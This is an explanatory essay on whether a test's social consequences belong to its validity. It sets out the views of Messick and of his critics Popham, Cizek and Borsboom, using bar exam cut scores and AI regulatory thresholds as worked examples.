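# Consequential validity: do the effects of a standard belong to its validity?

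## What are a cut score and its validity, and which effects are in dispute?

In educational and psychological testing, consequential validity is the claim that a test's validity depends on the social effects of using it as well as on what it measures. The American psychologist Samuel Messick made the best-known case for this claim, defining validity to cover both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. W. James Popham, Denny Borsboom and others replied that effects, however much they matter, should be considered separately from validity.

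The dispute extends beyond test theorists because scores are very often used to make decisions as well as to describe people. A licensing board draws a line on a score scale, and candidates below it may not practise. Governments and AI companies have begun to draw similar lines for AI models, with extra duties for models above them. Critics of such a line tend to argue from its effects, but it is not obvious whether those effects are evidence that the line is in the wrong place or only reasons to dislike it.

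### A licensing exam and its line

In most of the United States, a law graduate has to pass a bar exam before practising. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes exams for the states, has built a new one, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, first scheduled for July 2026. Because the exam is new, its designers had to make several decisions, publicly and all at once, that people take for granted in older exams.

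The *construct* is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure. For the bar exam, it is readiness for entry-level legal practice. Nobody can observe this directly in someone who has not yet practised, so the *score* serves as an indirect measure. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) describes a scale from 500 to 750. Each candidate receives one score on this scale, a weighted combination of their results on multiple-choice questions, drafting exercises and longer performance tasks.

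To decide who should get a licence, a board needs two things besides a score on that scale. Michael Kane, then NCBE's director of research, described both in The Bar Examiner (2002). The *performance standard* describes in words the level of competence that the decision requires. The *cut score*, or passing score, is the point on the scale that represents that level in practice. Candidates at or above it pass, and the rest fail.

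The performance standard for the new exam is a description of a "minimally qualified candidate" and contains no numbers. Smith (2025), of NCBE, reports that 84 judges, attorneys and educators from 40 jurisdictions (NCBE's brief counts 43) spent a full day debating it. Panelists tended to begin with an ideal lawyer in mind, and the facilitators had to redirect them to what public protection requires. The candidate they settled on can provide minimally safe and competent legal services and can handle routine or uncontested matters with little supervision. He or she has a broad but basic grasp of legal doctrine, and can draft an internal memo but often needs help when writing to a court.

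The numbers came afterwards. NCBE recommended a cut score between 610 and 620 and left the choice to each jurisdiction. According to the running list in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores*, Washington, Missouri and three other states chose 610, while Ohio, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and six others chose 620. A candidate who scores 615 therefore passes in Washington and fails in Ohio. Oregon's Supreme Court set the cut score at 615 for the July 2026 sitting and 620 for later ones, so a 617 there passes in July 2026 but fails afterwards. The construct, the scale and the panel's verbal standard are the same in all these cases, and only the cut score differs.

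Part of the spread in states' passing scores probably carries over from the old exam. NCBE's recommended conversion translates old passing scores point for point, so 260 becomes 610 and 270 becomes 620. A state that follows it keeps its old standard, along with whatever reasons its officials had for setting it.

Moving a cut score can matter more than anything else about a measurement. Kane's example is the body mass index, a ratio of weight to height. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the value at which an adult counts as overweight, from 28 to 25 for someone five foot six. This reclassified twenty-nine million Americans as overweight, although neither their weight nor the accuracy of their scales had changed. Kane and Kane (2018) point out that the committee had clinical research behind its decision. The research supported the general location of the new cut score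 but did not prove that it had to be exactly there.

### Two ways to classify a candidate wrongly

A board that uses a cut score can pass a candidate who does not meet the performance standard, or fail one who does. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, stress that these errors happen even when everyone does their job properly. An exam is a sample of the questions that examiners could have asked, candidates have good and bad days, and two candidates one point apart are for practical purposes indistinguishable. Better tests reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them.

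Nor can a board reduce both by moving the line. Raising it keeps out more of the unready and also more of the ready. Some invented figures make the trade-off concrete. Suppose 1,000 people sit the exam. With the line at 610, 60 unready candidates pass and 40 ready ones fail; with the line at 620, the figures are 35 and 90. Which line is better? Let $w$ be the number of wrongly failed candidates that would do as much harm as one wrongly passed candidate. Total harm is then $60w + 40$ at the lower line and $35w + 90$ at the higher one, and the higher line wins only if

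$$60w + 40 > 35w + 90, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > 2.$$

A good study might estimate the four counts, though this is difficult because people who fail the exam do not go on to practise, so nobody sees how they would have done. No study of the exam will produce $w$. Zieky and Perie make the same point without the algebra. For airline pilots, nearly everyone agrees that passing an unfit candidate is much worse than failing a fit one. For a school exam, reasonable people disagree about which mistake is worse because their values differ. Zieky and Perie add that if one of the errors did no harm, there would be no need for a cut score. For example, if passing unready candidates did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everyone.

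Kane and Kane describe how a standard for licensing lawyers can harm people by being too lenient or too strict. If it is too lenient, some clients get ineffective representation or malpractice, and the public trusts the profession less. If it is too strict, some competent graduates cannot work or repay their loans, and the public faces higher fees and busier lawyers because fewer people hold a licence.

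Both errors are defined by the performance standard. "Wrongly failed" means failed despite meeting the standard, so the count of errors depends on accepting it. Kane (2002) states plainly that competence as a lawyer comes in degrees and varies from one kind of legal work to another. Someone who finds the description of the minimally qualified candidate too demanding will say that the exam fails good lawyers, even if it sorted candidates exactly as the panel intended.

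### Validity, for the time being

As a working definition, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this definition, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, such as "a candidate at 610 or above is ready to practise law", rather than to the test itself. The same scores might support that interpretation but give no support to another, such as "the law schools with the highest averages teach best".

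The definition comes from the joint professional standards of three American testing and research associations, and not everyone accepts it. Shepard (2016) defends it as a consensus, reached after a century of disagreement, that makes interpretation and use a single idea. In the textbook *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, Bandalos (2018) repeats the definition but says that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate.

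Much of the difficulty comes from the word "use". If validity concerned only what a score means, the effects on people who fail would seem a separate matter. Effects are harder to exclude when validity also covers use, because a use has a purpose and can fail to achieve it or do too much harm in the process. They are harder still to exclude for cut scores. Kane's article sets two requirements: the passing score must match the performance standard, and the standard must be reasonable for the decision at hand. It is difficult to see how anyone could judge the second without considering the decision's effects. Cizek, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, goes further, holding that the validity of a standard does not exist apart from the values that define a desirable outcome. That is a strong claim, and a reader can accept the working definition of validity for tests without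 accepting Cizek's claim about cut scores.

### Two complaints about a passing score

People who object to a passing score usually have one of two complaints, which they often conflate. The first is that the score sorts people wrongly because it doesn't match the performance standard. Evidence for this would include lawyers who barely passed and whose supervisors then found them unsafe, or candidates who failed by a few points and passed at the next sitting without having learned anything in between.

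The other complaint is that the passing score does harm. Evidence of this would be legal fees, unpaid student debt, rural counties without a lawyer, or one group of candidates failing far more often than another. Kane and Kane show how easily such a gap in failure rates arises. When the passing score falls in the middle of one group's scores and in the thin lower tail of another's, moving it slightly changes the first group's failure rate a great deal but barely affects the second's.

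Either complaint can be true without the other. An exam that never misclassified anyone could still leave a county without lawyers if few of the people willing to live there met the standard. Frequent misclassification could do little damage if people who failed could retake the exam for free the following week.

But sometimes the harm points to a fault in how the exam sorts people. Suppose the exam rewards fast typing, which has little to do with readiness to practise. Slow typists who would make good lawyers fail and lose a year's income. An investigator might notice the lost income first, ask who was losing it, and so discover the fault in the exam. Here the harm looks like evidence about what the scores mean, whereas the empty county does not. The dispute over consequential validity is largely about whether harm is ever evidence about validity and, if so, whether it counts only in cases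 like the typists'.

### AI thresholds as cut scores

An AI threshold has the same parts as a passing score: a measured quantity, a line on it, and duties for a model or developer above the line, such as testing, reporting or tighter security. The thresholds now in use differ mainly in what they measure.

Some standards measure *training compute*, the amount of arithmetic used to build a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Others measure *capability*, what a model can do when evaluators test it. OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safeguards for models that reach High or Critical levels of dangerous capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A third group measures *company size*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial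 Intelligence Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The vocabulary of the bar exam carries over as follows.

| | Bar exam | AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Readiness for entry-level legal practice | Capacity of a model to cause serious harm |
| Score | Exam result from 500 to 750 | Training compute, evaluation result or revenue |
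| Performance standard | The minimally qualified candidate | The level of danger at which extra duties should begin |
| Cut score | 610 to 620, depending on jurisdiction | A figure such as $10^{25}$ operations |
| Error of leniency | An unready candidate passes | *Missed danger*: a dangerous model or use escapes the duties |
| Error of strictness | A ready candidate fails | *False alarm*: a harmless model comes under the duties |

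The fit is looser than it looks in the table. The direction reverses, since a high score allows a law graduate to practise but imposes duties on an AI developer. The measured quantities also differ. Exam questions are, more or less, samples of legal work, and capability evaluations are at least meant to sample the dangerous behaviour. Compute is only an indirect sign of that behaviour, closer to the height and weight rules that American police and fire departments once used as a stand-in for strength. Kane recounts how courts threw out many of those rules because nobody had shown a link to job performance, and how employers moved to tests such as aerobic capacity, which research did tie to fighting fires. An indirect sign can still be useful if it is easy to measure and available early. Revenue is even less direct, and the plainest reason for a revenue threshold is that large firms can better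 afford to comply.

Three effects of AI thresholds are in dispute. The *burden* is the expense, staffing and delay that the duties impose on the developers they cover. The *missed dangers* are the harmful models and uses that fall below the threshold or that it doesn't measure. The effect on *competition* is how a threshold changes which companies enter the market, grow or fall behind.

The complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models seems to be about sorting, like the complaint that an exam licenses unready lawyers. The burden on developers is only partly a sorting problem, because some of it falls on developers of harmless models that the threshold wrongly flags and the rest on developers whose models it classifies correctly. The effect on competition has the least to do with sorting, since a threshold could separate dangerous models from harmless ones without error and still change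 which companies survive.

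## What did Messick claim about the social consequences of testing?

Messick worked at the Educational Testing Service, a large American test developer, and developed his view of consequences over about thirty years, starting with a 1964 paper. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) separated two questions about a test. Whether the test is an adequate measure is a scientific question, which statistical and other evidence can settle. Whether it is appropriate to use the test for a given purpose is an ethical question, which requires weighing the likely social consequences. This separation resembles what his critics later recommended, but Messick wanted the answers to both questions to count towards validity. *American Psychologist* published an article of the same title in November 1980.

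The 1979 paper already considered evidence and consequences for both the interpretation and the use of scores, which makes four combinations. *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests* (1981) kept the same scheme. In *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* (1988), Messick argued that a single concept of validity had to cover both the science and the ethics. His best-known statement is a ninety-page handbook chapter from 1989 that Shepard, in *Evaluating Test Validity*, calls a landmark.

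In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick summarises his mature view that validity is an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness" of interpretations and actions based on scores. In 1979 he had treated adequacy as a scientific question and appropriateness as a separate, ethical one.

### One exam in four cells

Messick arranged his four combinations in a table that he called a progressive matrix. *Construct validity*, the evidence and reasoning behind a claim about what scores mean, appears in every cell, and the other cells add something to it. For the bar exam, the cells hold questions like these:

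| | Interpreting the scores | Using the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential basis | Do the scores reflect readiness for entry-level practice? | Does that readiness matter for licensing, and do the exam's benefits justify its costs? |
| Consequential basis | What values come with calling the attribute "competence"? | What happens to clients, candidates and communities when boards license by score? |

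To gather evidence for interpretation, an investigator might check whether experienced lawyers outscore first-year students, or whether candidates find the right answers by legal reasoning rather than by picking up clues in the wording. Evidence for use must also show what Messick called relevance and utility. An exam could measure legal knowledge very well and still be a poor basis for licensing. It would lack relevance if knowledge had little to do with how safely people practise, and utility if it cost a great deal and kept out few unsafe lawyers.

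The consequential basis of interpretation covers the values in a construct's name and in the theory behind it. Saying that someone lacks "minimum competence" criticises them as well as describing them, and the phrase makes exclusion seem the natural response. Messick recommended assessing the last cell, the consequences of use, by comparing a test with other ways of serving the same purpose. A board might compare its exam with a period of supervised practice. Supporters of either would then have to explain how they weigh protection for clients against delay and expense for graduates.

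Messick admitted that the cells overlap, because interpreting a score is a way of using it, social consequences are a form of evidence, and utility belongs in both rows. He attributed the overlap to dividing what is really a single concept.

In the philosophical essay *Samuel Messick’s Consequential Validity*, Orton (1998) read more into the division between the rows, taking them to mark two kinds of practical problem. Physicists have few difficulties with electrons, but executing a prisoner with electricity is morally contentious. Hardly anyone objects to praising schoolchildren, but nobody fully understands how praise affects their test scores. More research would help with the praise but would not settle the execution. Orton wanted testers to keep the two kinds of problem apart so that they would not treat candidates as things. That advice fits Messick's position in 1979 better than his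 position in 1995, when he wrote that "validity and values are one imperative, not two".

### Six aspects and two flaws

Messick also divided construct validity into six aspects, which work as a checklist for anyone defending a use of scores. The *content* aspect concerns whether the tasks cover the important parts of the construct, such as the work that new lawyers do. The *substantive* aspect concerns whether candidates actually use the mental processes that the tasks are meant to require. The *structural* aspect concerns whether the scoring reflects how the skills fit together. For example, the new bar exam's single weighted score lets strong multiple-choice answers make up for weak drafting, and anyone defending that score has to argue that this makes sense for lawyers. *Generalizability* is the extent to which results would hold with other tasks, graders, occasions and groups. The *external*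 aspect covers relationships with other measures, such as supervisors' ratings.

The sixth, *consequential* aspect covers the values involved in acting on scores and the effects of doing so, good or bad, intended or unintended, immediate or delayed. Messick included effects that had not happened yet "with some trepidation", because forecasting is hard, but forecasts can help people see where to look for side effects and give them time to prevent harm. He also wanted evidence of good effects, such as the improvement in teaching that reformers in the 1990s gave as one reason for adopting performance assessments, in which students carry out realistic tasks.

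Messick held that no single aspect establishes validity. He allowed a tester to omit one kind of evidence if the rest made a compelling case and there was a defensible reason for the gap. Presumably this applies to consequences as well, so his theory does not require every test developer to study social effects.

Messick traced invalid scores to two flaws. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. A bar exam with no drafting would underrepresent readiness for practice, and candidates who write well but do poorly on multiple-choice questions would have no chance to show their writing skill. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the test is too broad, and scores vary because of something outside the construct. Difficult prose can make a history exam unfairly hard for students who know the history but read poorly. A reading test can also be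 unfairly easy for students who have already seen the passage.

Whether something is irrelevant depends on how people define the construct, which Messick called a "tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematics looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is clearly relevant to "mathematical power", a broader construct that an American association of mathematics teachers adopted in 1989. Similarly, a reading requirement that distorts a measure of historical knowledge may be appropriate in a test that predicts performance in a job that requires a lot of reading.

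### When harm counts against validity

Messick writes that "it is not that adverse social consequences of test use render the use invalid". He treats them as a measurement problem when they result from either of the two flaws, underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, and validators then have to investigate them. He treats consequences that result from an accurate description of people as a problem of social policy.

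Suppose that 80 per cent of one group of candidates pass a bar exam and 60 per cent of another. The board then relaxes the time limits for a comparable set of candidates, and the pass rates become 81 and 75 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 6, so time pressure probably accounts for the other 14. If speed has nothing to do with readiness to practise, those 14 points are evidence of irrelevant variance. The remaining 6 might reflect a real difference in readiness, perhaps because one group attended worse-funded law schools. In that case the scores are accurate, and whoever funds the schools would have to fix the problem.

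Both steps in this reasoning can be disputed. New lawyers work to deadlines, so a board could argue that some speed belongs in the construct, which would make part of the 14 points accurate rather than a flaw. Finding no second flaw also doesn't prove that the last 6 points are accurate, since the exam might leave out a skill at which the lower-scoring group excels. Messick's condition sorts effects by their causes, and people often disagree about those causes.

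The condition is narrower than the view people often credit to him. *Where My Social Justice Warriors At* (2019), a blog post from the National Council on Measurement in Education, argues that researchers who discover negative social consequences should re-examine the proposed use. Messick would presumably welcome this, but on his account they might find that the use is still valid even though the harm remains. Smolkowski's *Social Consequences of Educational Measures* (2023) is closer to Messick's position because it ties unintended consequences to scores that capture only part of a construct or something unrelated to it.

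The label "consequential validity" has probably added to the confusion. Messick wrote in 1995 that evidence about consequences should not be treated as a separate type of validity with that name. He had argued for years against separate types, because a tester who can choose among them will choose whichever is easiest to demonstrate. A separate type would also suggest that a test could pass on measurement and fail on consequences, or the reverse, whereas for Messick consequences matter because of what they reveal about the meaning and worth of the scores. Orton's essay still associated the phrase with him in 1998, and the association has lasted.

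### Why bring in values at all?

Some measurement specialists complained that including values and social consequences overloaded the idea of validity. Messick replied that he was adding nothing, since values had always been part of what scores mean, and that he only wanted people to examine them openly. In 1980, he gave the example of a personality scale that runs from "flexibility" to "rigidity". If its makers had called the two ends "confusion" and "control", the same answers would have made a different impression.

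Anita Hubley and Bruno Zumbo, two measurement researchers who defended Messick in 2011, describe how such assumptions can become self-confirming. Existing questionnaires show more depression among women than among men. Researchers then expect any good new questionnaire to show the same difference, and doubt one that does not. If the original questions were biased, that bias becomes part of the theory of depression and then of the standard for judging later questionnaires.

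Decisions to act on scores involve values more directly, as when a licensing board weighs the risk of failing qualified candidates against the risk of passing unqualified ones. In *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1998) argues that fairness also requires value judgements throughout the testing process.

These examples make a good case that "competence" and "rigidity" are not neutral words and that a tester should defend the choice of them. But they don't show that what happens to people after the exam is part of the exam's validity. A critic could accept everything Messick says about labels and still treat unpaid student debt as a separate matter. To count the debt as part of validity, Messick needs his broader claim that validity covers actions as well as interpretations, which his critics reject.

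### Performance standards and adjusted scores

In *Standards-Based Score Interpretation*, Messick (1994) applied the same ideas to the verbal descriptions that define levels of performance. He held that the construct validity of a performance standard depends on whether higher levels represent more complex forms of the construct or merely more irrelevant difficulty. For example, a higher standard for lawyers might reasonably require them to notice a legal problem the client has not mentioned. If it only required them to get through longer documents in the same time, it might be harder to meet without representing any more legal skill. Messick also wanted each description to state the knowledge and skills used at that level, so that it could certify what a student had achieved and give the student a goal.

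These criteria can show that a standard describes a real level of skill, but they don't determine which level a board should require. A more demanding and a less demanding description of a lawyer could both meet them.

Messick also held that good social effects do not make a distorted score valid. Some American employers and agencies had adjusted test scores to help minority applicants, for instance by ranking candidates only against others in their own group. Messick described this as deliberate use of construct-irrelevant variance to get a desired social result. He called such procedures controversial and did not argue here for or against them as policy, but he insisted that they distort what the scores originally meant and that psychologists should distinguish them from valid assessment. This is consistent with his condition, under which harm does not make an accurate score invalid.

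### Do effects do any work of their own?

A difficulty for Messick's view is that harm itself seems to add nothing to a judgment of validity. If the harm comes from a flaw in the exam, the flaw makes the scores misleading, and would do so even if nobody suffered. If the harm comes from accurate measurement, Messick says it does not count against validity. A validator could apparently look for flaws and ignore effects altogether.

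One answer is that nobody starts with a complete list of the flaws. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its exam contains some serious source of irrelevant difficulty. Suppose also that a large gap between two groups would appear 60 per cent of the time if the flaw existed and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. Once the gap appears, the probability of the flaw is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25.$$

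The gap has raised the probability from 10 to 25 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate but far from proof. It also suggests looking at whatever the lower-scoring group finds hard for reasons unconnected with law. Testers can also use an analysis of *differential item functioning* to check whether people of similar ability but from different groups do unequally well on particular questions. But that method can only examine questions that are on the exam. If the exam leaves out a skill, testers may not discover the omission until capable people fail or unsafe ones begin to practise.

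On this answer, effects matter to validity only as clues to a flaw, and they stop mattering once the investigator has found the flaw or ruled it out. Hubley and Zumbo provide a stronger answer. They consider a state-wide numeracy test that leads more teachers to teach to the test. If pupils drill the usual kinds of question, their scores may rise without much change in their numeracy. A careful study before the test's introduction might have found nothing wrong, because the scores did reflect numeracy then. Testing itself created the flaw, and a validator who ignored effects would go on relying on outdated evidence. Messick's account can accommodate this case, since he regarded unintended consequences as part of the network of relationships that gives a construct its meaning, and validation as a process that never finishes.

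Hubley and Zumbo think that many of Messick's critics misread him, partly because of his matrix. It gave consequences their own row, equal in size to the row for evidence, so readers saw consequences as competing with evidence. Hubley and Zumbo redrew the matrix with consequences inside the evidential basis. They also stress that by consequences Messick meant the effects of legitimate testing, and that he left misuse out of validity. If a harm can be traced to one of the two flaws, the construct or the test has to change. Otherwise, the harm lies outside validity. Hubley and Zumbo add effects on individuals to Messick's social ones, and distinguish intended consequences from unintended side effects.

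This is probably the most defensible version of Messick's position, but it has two weak points. Hubley and Zumbo class financial penalties for schools with poor results, under the US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, as misuse caused by outside politics. But holding schools to account was a central purpose of that law, and the officials who ran it would hardly have called the penalties misuse. If defenders can reclassify any harmful use as misuse, the harm never has to count against a test's validity. Hubley and Zumbo also suggest that when a test's effects clash with society's goals, people may adjust constructs, theories and measurement until values, purposes and consequences agree. That could mean discovering that the old construct left something out, or redefining competence until the desired people pass, which looks much like the distortion Messick warned about in adjusted scores. In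 principle, Messick's own criterion would separate the two cases, since it requires evidence and argument that the added element belongs to the construct.

Messick's own text has a further problem, which Hubley and Zumbo do not resolve. He counted utility, the benefits of testing relative to its costs, as part of the evidence for a use. A bar exam might measure readiness perfectly, protect clients a little and leave several rural counties without a lawyer. If the lack of lawyers is a cost, it reduces the exam's utility and so weakens the case for using it. But under Messick's condition, it results from accurate measurement and is therefore a matter of social policy, not validity. He could reply that low utility makes a use unwise without making it invalid, but that would separate the worth of a use from its validity, which his unified view was supposed to join.

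## Why do Popham and Borsboom keep consequences out of validity?

Messick wanted a single judgement to cover both what scores mean and whether it is right to use them. His critics separated the two questions, for different reasons. The American testing specialists W. James Popham and William Mehrens thought that an accurate inference and a worthwhile use are separate achievements, and that using one word for both makes it hard to tell which is missing. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity so narrowly that it excludes social effects, bias and imprecision. Someone could accept Popham and Mehrens's argument and still think this definition is much too narrow.

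### Accuracy and merit

In his 1997 article "Consequential Validity: Right Concern – Wrong Concept", Popham agreed that people should study the effects of tests. But he opposed treating those effects as part of validity, because doing so confuses the accuracy of an inference with the merit of a use. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, quote his prediction that such a union "will not be symbiotic, it will be septic". Popham also thought that the existing concept of validity was complicated enough, and that educators would find a wider one extremely hard to understand.

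The confusion would matter in practice. If newspapers reported both inconsistent grading and a county's lack of lawyers as "bar exam found invalid", a state legislature couldn't tell from the headline whether to retrain the graders or pay lawyers to move to the county.

Mehrens used a medical example in the same journal that year, and Cizek repeats it in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. A man has an elevated level of PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use as a sign of prostate cancer. Mehrens thought it "unwise" to confound whether the reading accurately indicates cancer with what happens to the man after treatment. If surgery left many such men worse off than the cancer would have, doctors would have a good reason to operate less often, but the blood test would be no worse at detecting cancer.

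The example is convincing about surgery, but some of what happens after a test does bear on its accuracy. If surgeons kept removing tissue and finding no cancer in it, that would be evidence against the blood test. Later findings therefore bear on the test's accuracy only if they reveal the man's condition when he was tested, not just how he fared afterward.

Mehrens also starts from an "elevated" reading. A laboratory measures only a concentration, and somebody has to decide how high a concentration counts as elevated. The harm that surgery does is relevant to that decision, because the more harm it does, the more reason doctors have to wait for a higher reading before acting. The example therefore separates the effects of treatment from the accuracy of the measurement, but not from the choice of cutoff.

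### Two questions that need different evidence

Cizek turned this separation into a procedure with two questions: what the scores mean, and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. He calls work on the first question *validation* and work on the second *justification*. For a biology exam at the end of a school course, validation concerns whether the scores reflect mastery of the curriculum, and justification concerns whether the state should withhold a diploma from pupils who do badly.

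A study showing that the exam's questions match the curriculum is evidence about what the scores mean, but it doesn't support making the exam a condition of graduating. Another study might find that the diploma requirement keeps more pupils in school. That would be evidence about use, and it wouldn't show that any of the questions matched the curriculum. Cizek calls such evidence non-compensatory, because a lot of evidence about meaning can't make up for a lack of evidence about use, or the reverse. He also puts meaning before use. A state shouldn't act on scores if it doesn't know what they mean, so validation is necessary for justification, though never sufficient.

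Cizek still cares about the effects of tests, and he accepts that researchers' values influence which evidence they look for and how they weigh it. To justify using a test, he proposes four kinds of evidence (consequences, costs, alternatives to the test, and fairness) and suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes are worth having. He fears that without such rigorous methods, the loudest or best-funded groups will decide how institutions use tests.

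Cizek lists false-positive and false-negative rates as evidence about consequences, on the justification side of his scheme, even though they look like the plainest evidence of whether an exam sorts people correctly. For a bar exam, these are the rates at which it passes unready candidates and fails ready ones. Such errors appear only once a board has set a passing score and begun to act on it, whereas a score of 615 has the same meaning whether a state passes candidates at 610 or at 620.

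From non-compensation Cizek concludes that nobody can combine the two kinds of evidence into one judgement, and he points out that nobody has ever produced the integrated judgement that Messick called for. The conclusion doesn't follow. Let $M$ be the support for the meaning of the scores and $U$ the support for their use, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the overall judgement were an average, strength on one side would conceal weakness on the other: $M = 0.1$ and $U = 0.9$ would average 0.5, the same as two middling results. But the overall judgement could instead be the lower of the two,

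$$\min(M, U) = 0.1,$$

and then neither side compensates for the other. A doctor who declares a patient fit for an operation combines evidence about the heart and the lungs in roughly this way. Cizek himself calls testing "defensible" only when both meaning and use have support, which looks like an integrated judgement under another name. What his argument does rule out is averaging.

Shepard answers the historical point differently. She thinks Cizek is looking for a synthesis in a single publication when it is more likely to be spread over a programme of research. Her examples include two panels of the US National Research Council, one on IQ tests in special education and one on an aptitude test for referring people to employers. She admits that complete syntheses are uncommon.

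### What the golf balls revealed

Cizek allows that, on rare occasions, data from a test in use can change what people believe its scores mean. His example comes from a 1980 address by Robert Guion, an industrial psychologist. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line at a fixed distance, and the experimenters judged them on speed. When the line was very close, more of the men "failed", because their arms were longer on average and they were too cramped to move quickly.

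The gap led to the discovery that the scores depended partly on arm length. Messick would call arm length a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and Cizek uses the same term. Cizek says the failure rate was evidence that the experimenters had specified "packing speed" badly. But he adds that the consequences didn't affect the accuracy of the inference, since women really were faster packers under those conditions.

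Suppose that women pack 50 cartons an hour at the short distance and men pack 40, but everyone packs 50 once somebody moves the line back. Women then pack faster at the short distance, but they are not faster packers in general. Cizek's qualification "under those conditions" makes the interpretation true by limiting it to the short distance, the condition that the gap had exposed. An employer who wanted to know about packing speed in general would have interpreted the scores more broadly, and the gap was evidence that this broader interpretation was invalid. If the employer's own line stood at the short distance and nobody could move it, the scores would predict performance well, and the fault would lie in the design of the workplace.

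So Cizek concedes most of Messick's condition, that harm counts against validity when it comes from a flaw in the measurement. They still disagree, partly about how often this happens. Cizek thinks it is rare, and that people who talk about consequential validity usually mean policy effects unrelated to what scores mean. He doesn't offer a count, and it would be hard to make one, because investigators who never look at effects won't find the flaws that effects would have revealed.

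In another way the concession is small. The gap was a difference in scores, and it would have existed even if the experimenters had thrown the results away. Cizek's own scheme lists comparisons of group averages as evidence about meaning, so he hardly needed a special exception. He would have more trouble with a case like Hubley and Zumbo's numeracy test, where using the scores spoils them.

Welner, in *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests*, describes a policy that could have the same result. Several American states began using pupils' test results to evaluate their teachers. According to an advocacy group that favoured the practice, four states gave pupil achievement an important part in these evaluations in 2009, and twenty gave it a significant or dominant part in 2012. Unlike a PSA reading, which doesn't alter the prostate, a test used to decide teachers' jobs can alter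 the learning it is supposed to measure. Welner points out that Mehrens was writing about tests whose overwhelming purpose was to measure what pupils had learned.

Welner then compares two imaginary tests, one that is poor by the usual technical standards but focuses on complex, applied work, and another that is technically sound but covers superficial learning. The first may do more for teaching, because teachers will prepare pupils for complex work. Anyone who follows Cizek's order would reject it before considering that effect. That may be the right decision, since the state would also be using poor measurements to dismiss teachers. Welner grants that there may be good reasons to keep consequences out of the definition of validity. He cares more that somebody checks the effects of a policy before officials use tests to drive it.

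### A definition with no room for effects

For Borsboom and colleagues, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. A thermometer qualifies because temperature exists and differences in temperature move the mercury. This definition implies that researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, and worry less about how the attribute is related to others.

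Elsewhere Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate the question of what it means for a test to be valid from the questions of how people can know that it is valid, how they can investigate this, and when and how they should use the scores. They class the last question as ethical and deliberately leave it aside, which is why their account doesn't include effects.

A simple model of an exam shows how much else is missing. Suppose that a candidate's score is

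$$X = aR + bT + e,$$

where $R$ is readiness to practise law, $T$ is typing speed, and $e$ is luck on the day. If readiness exists, the exam is valid as long as $a$ is not zero. A large $b$ means that slow typists lose marks for a reason unconnected with law, which makes the exam biased against any group that types slowly, but it doesn't change $a$. Large swings in $e$ make the exam imprecise and don't change $a$ either. How well $X$ predicts a lawyer's later work depends on things outside the equation, such as the quality of supervision in the first job. And what happens to candidates and clients after a board acts on $X$ comes too late to affect how $X$ arose.

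Borsboom and colleagues exclude far more from validity than Cizek does. In a passage that Shepard quotes, they say that claiming validity doesn't mean claiming reliability, predictive adequacy or absence of bias. They admit that their concept "covers less ground". A test can be valid in this sense even if it has Messick's flaw of irrelevant variance. The golf-ball test was a valid measure of packing speed if packing speed made some difference to the results, no matter how much arm length also affected them.

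In his review of *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, the field's main handbook, Borsboom (2009) complains that its 779 pages define neither validity nor measurement. He compares validity with truth, which we can define as correspondence to the facts without knowing what evidence would establish any particular statement. Similarly, he thinks it is easy to define validity, harder to say which tests plausibly have it, and hard or impossible to specify in general what would prove it. In his view, researchers who skip the definition can't finish the other tasks because they don't know what they are trying to find out.

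The comparison with truth implies that effects can't be part of what validity is, but they could still be evidence of whether a test has it. If supervisors found no difference between new lawyers with very high scores and those who barely passed, that would be some reason to suspect that $a$ is close to zero. Borsboom and colleagues would presumably prefer evidence about how readiness produces scores, since two groups of lawyers might do equally well at work for many reasons.

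Borsboom also insists that a score can be useful without measuring anything. His deliberately silly example multiplies a person's year of birth by their height and divides the result by the square root of the number in their postal code. Somebody might find a use for the answer, but it measures no attribute. Exams that add together several distinct abilities pose the problem more seriously. If "readiness to practise" is only a name for a bundle of legal knowledge, drafting and research skills, there may be no single attribute for the bar exam's total score to measure. The exam would then fail the first part of the definition, but it might still be a sensible way to license lawyers.

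As a measure of how dangerous an AI model is, training compute probably fails the second part. More compute tends to make a model more capable, but the model's capability doesn't cause how much compute was used to train it. On this definition, compute can at best predict danger, which may be all a regulator needs.

### A line on a valid scale

Borsboom and colleagues define validity for tests, not for passing scores. Their definition seems to imply, though they don't say so, that a test can be valid while a passing score on its scale is neither valid nor invalid. When a state moves its passing score from 610 to 620, readiness affects exam scores exactly as it did before. Similarly, a thermometer can be a valid measure of temperature, but the choice of 38 degrees as the point at which to keep a child home from school can only be sensible or foolish.

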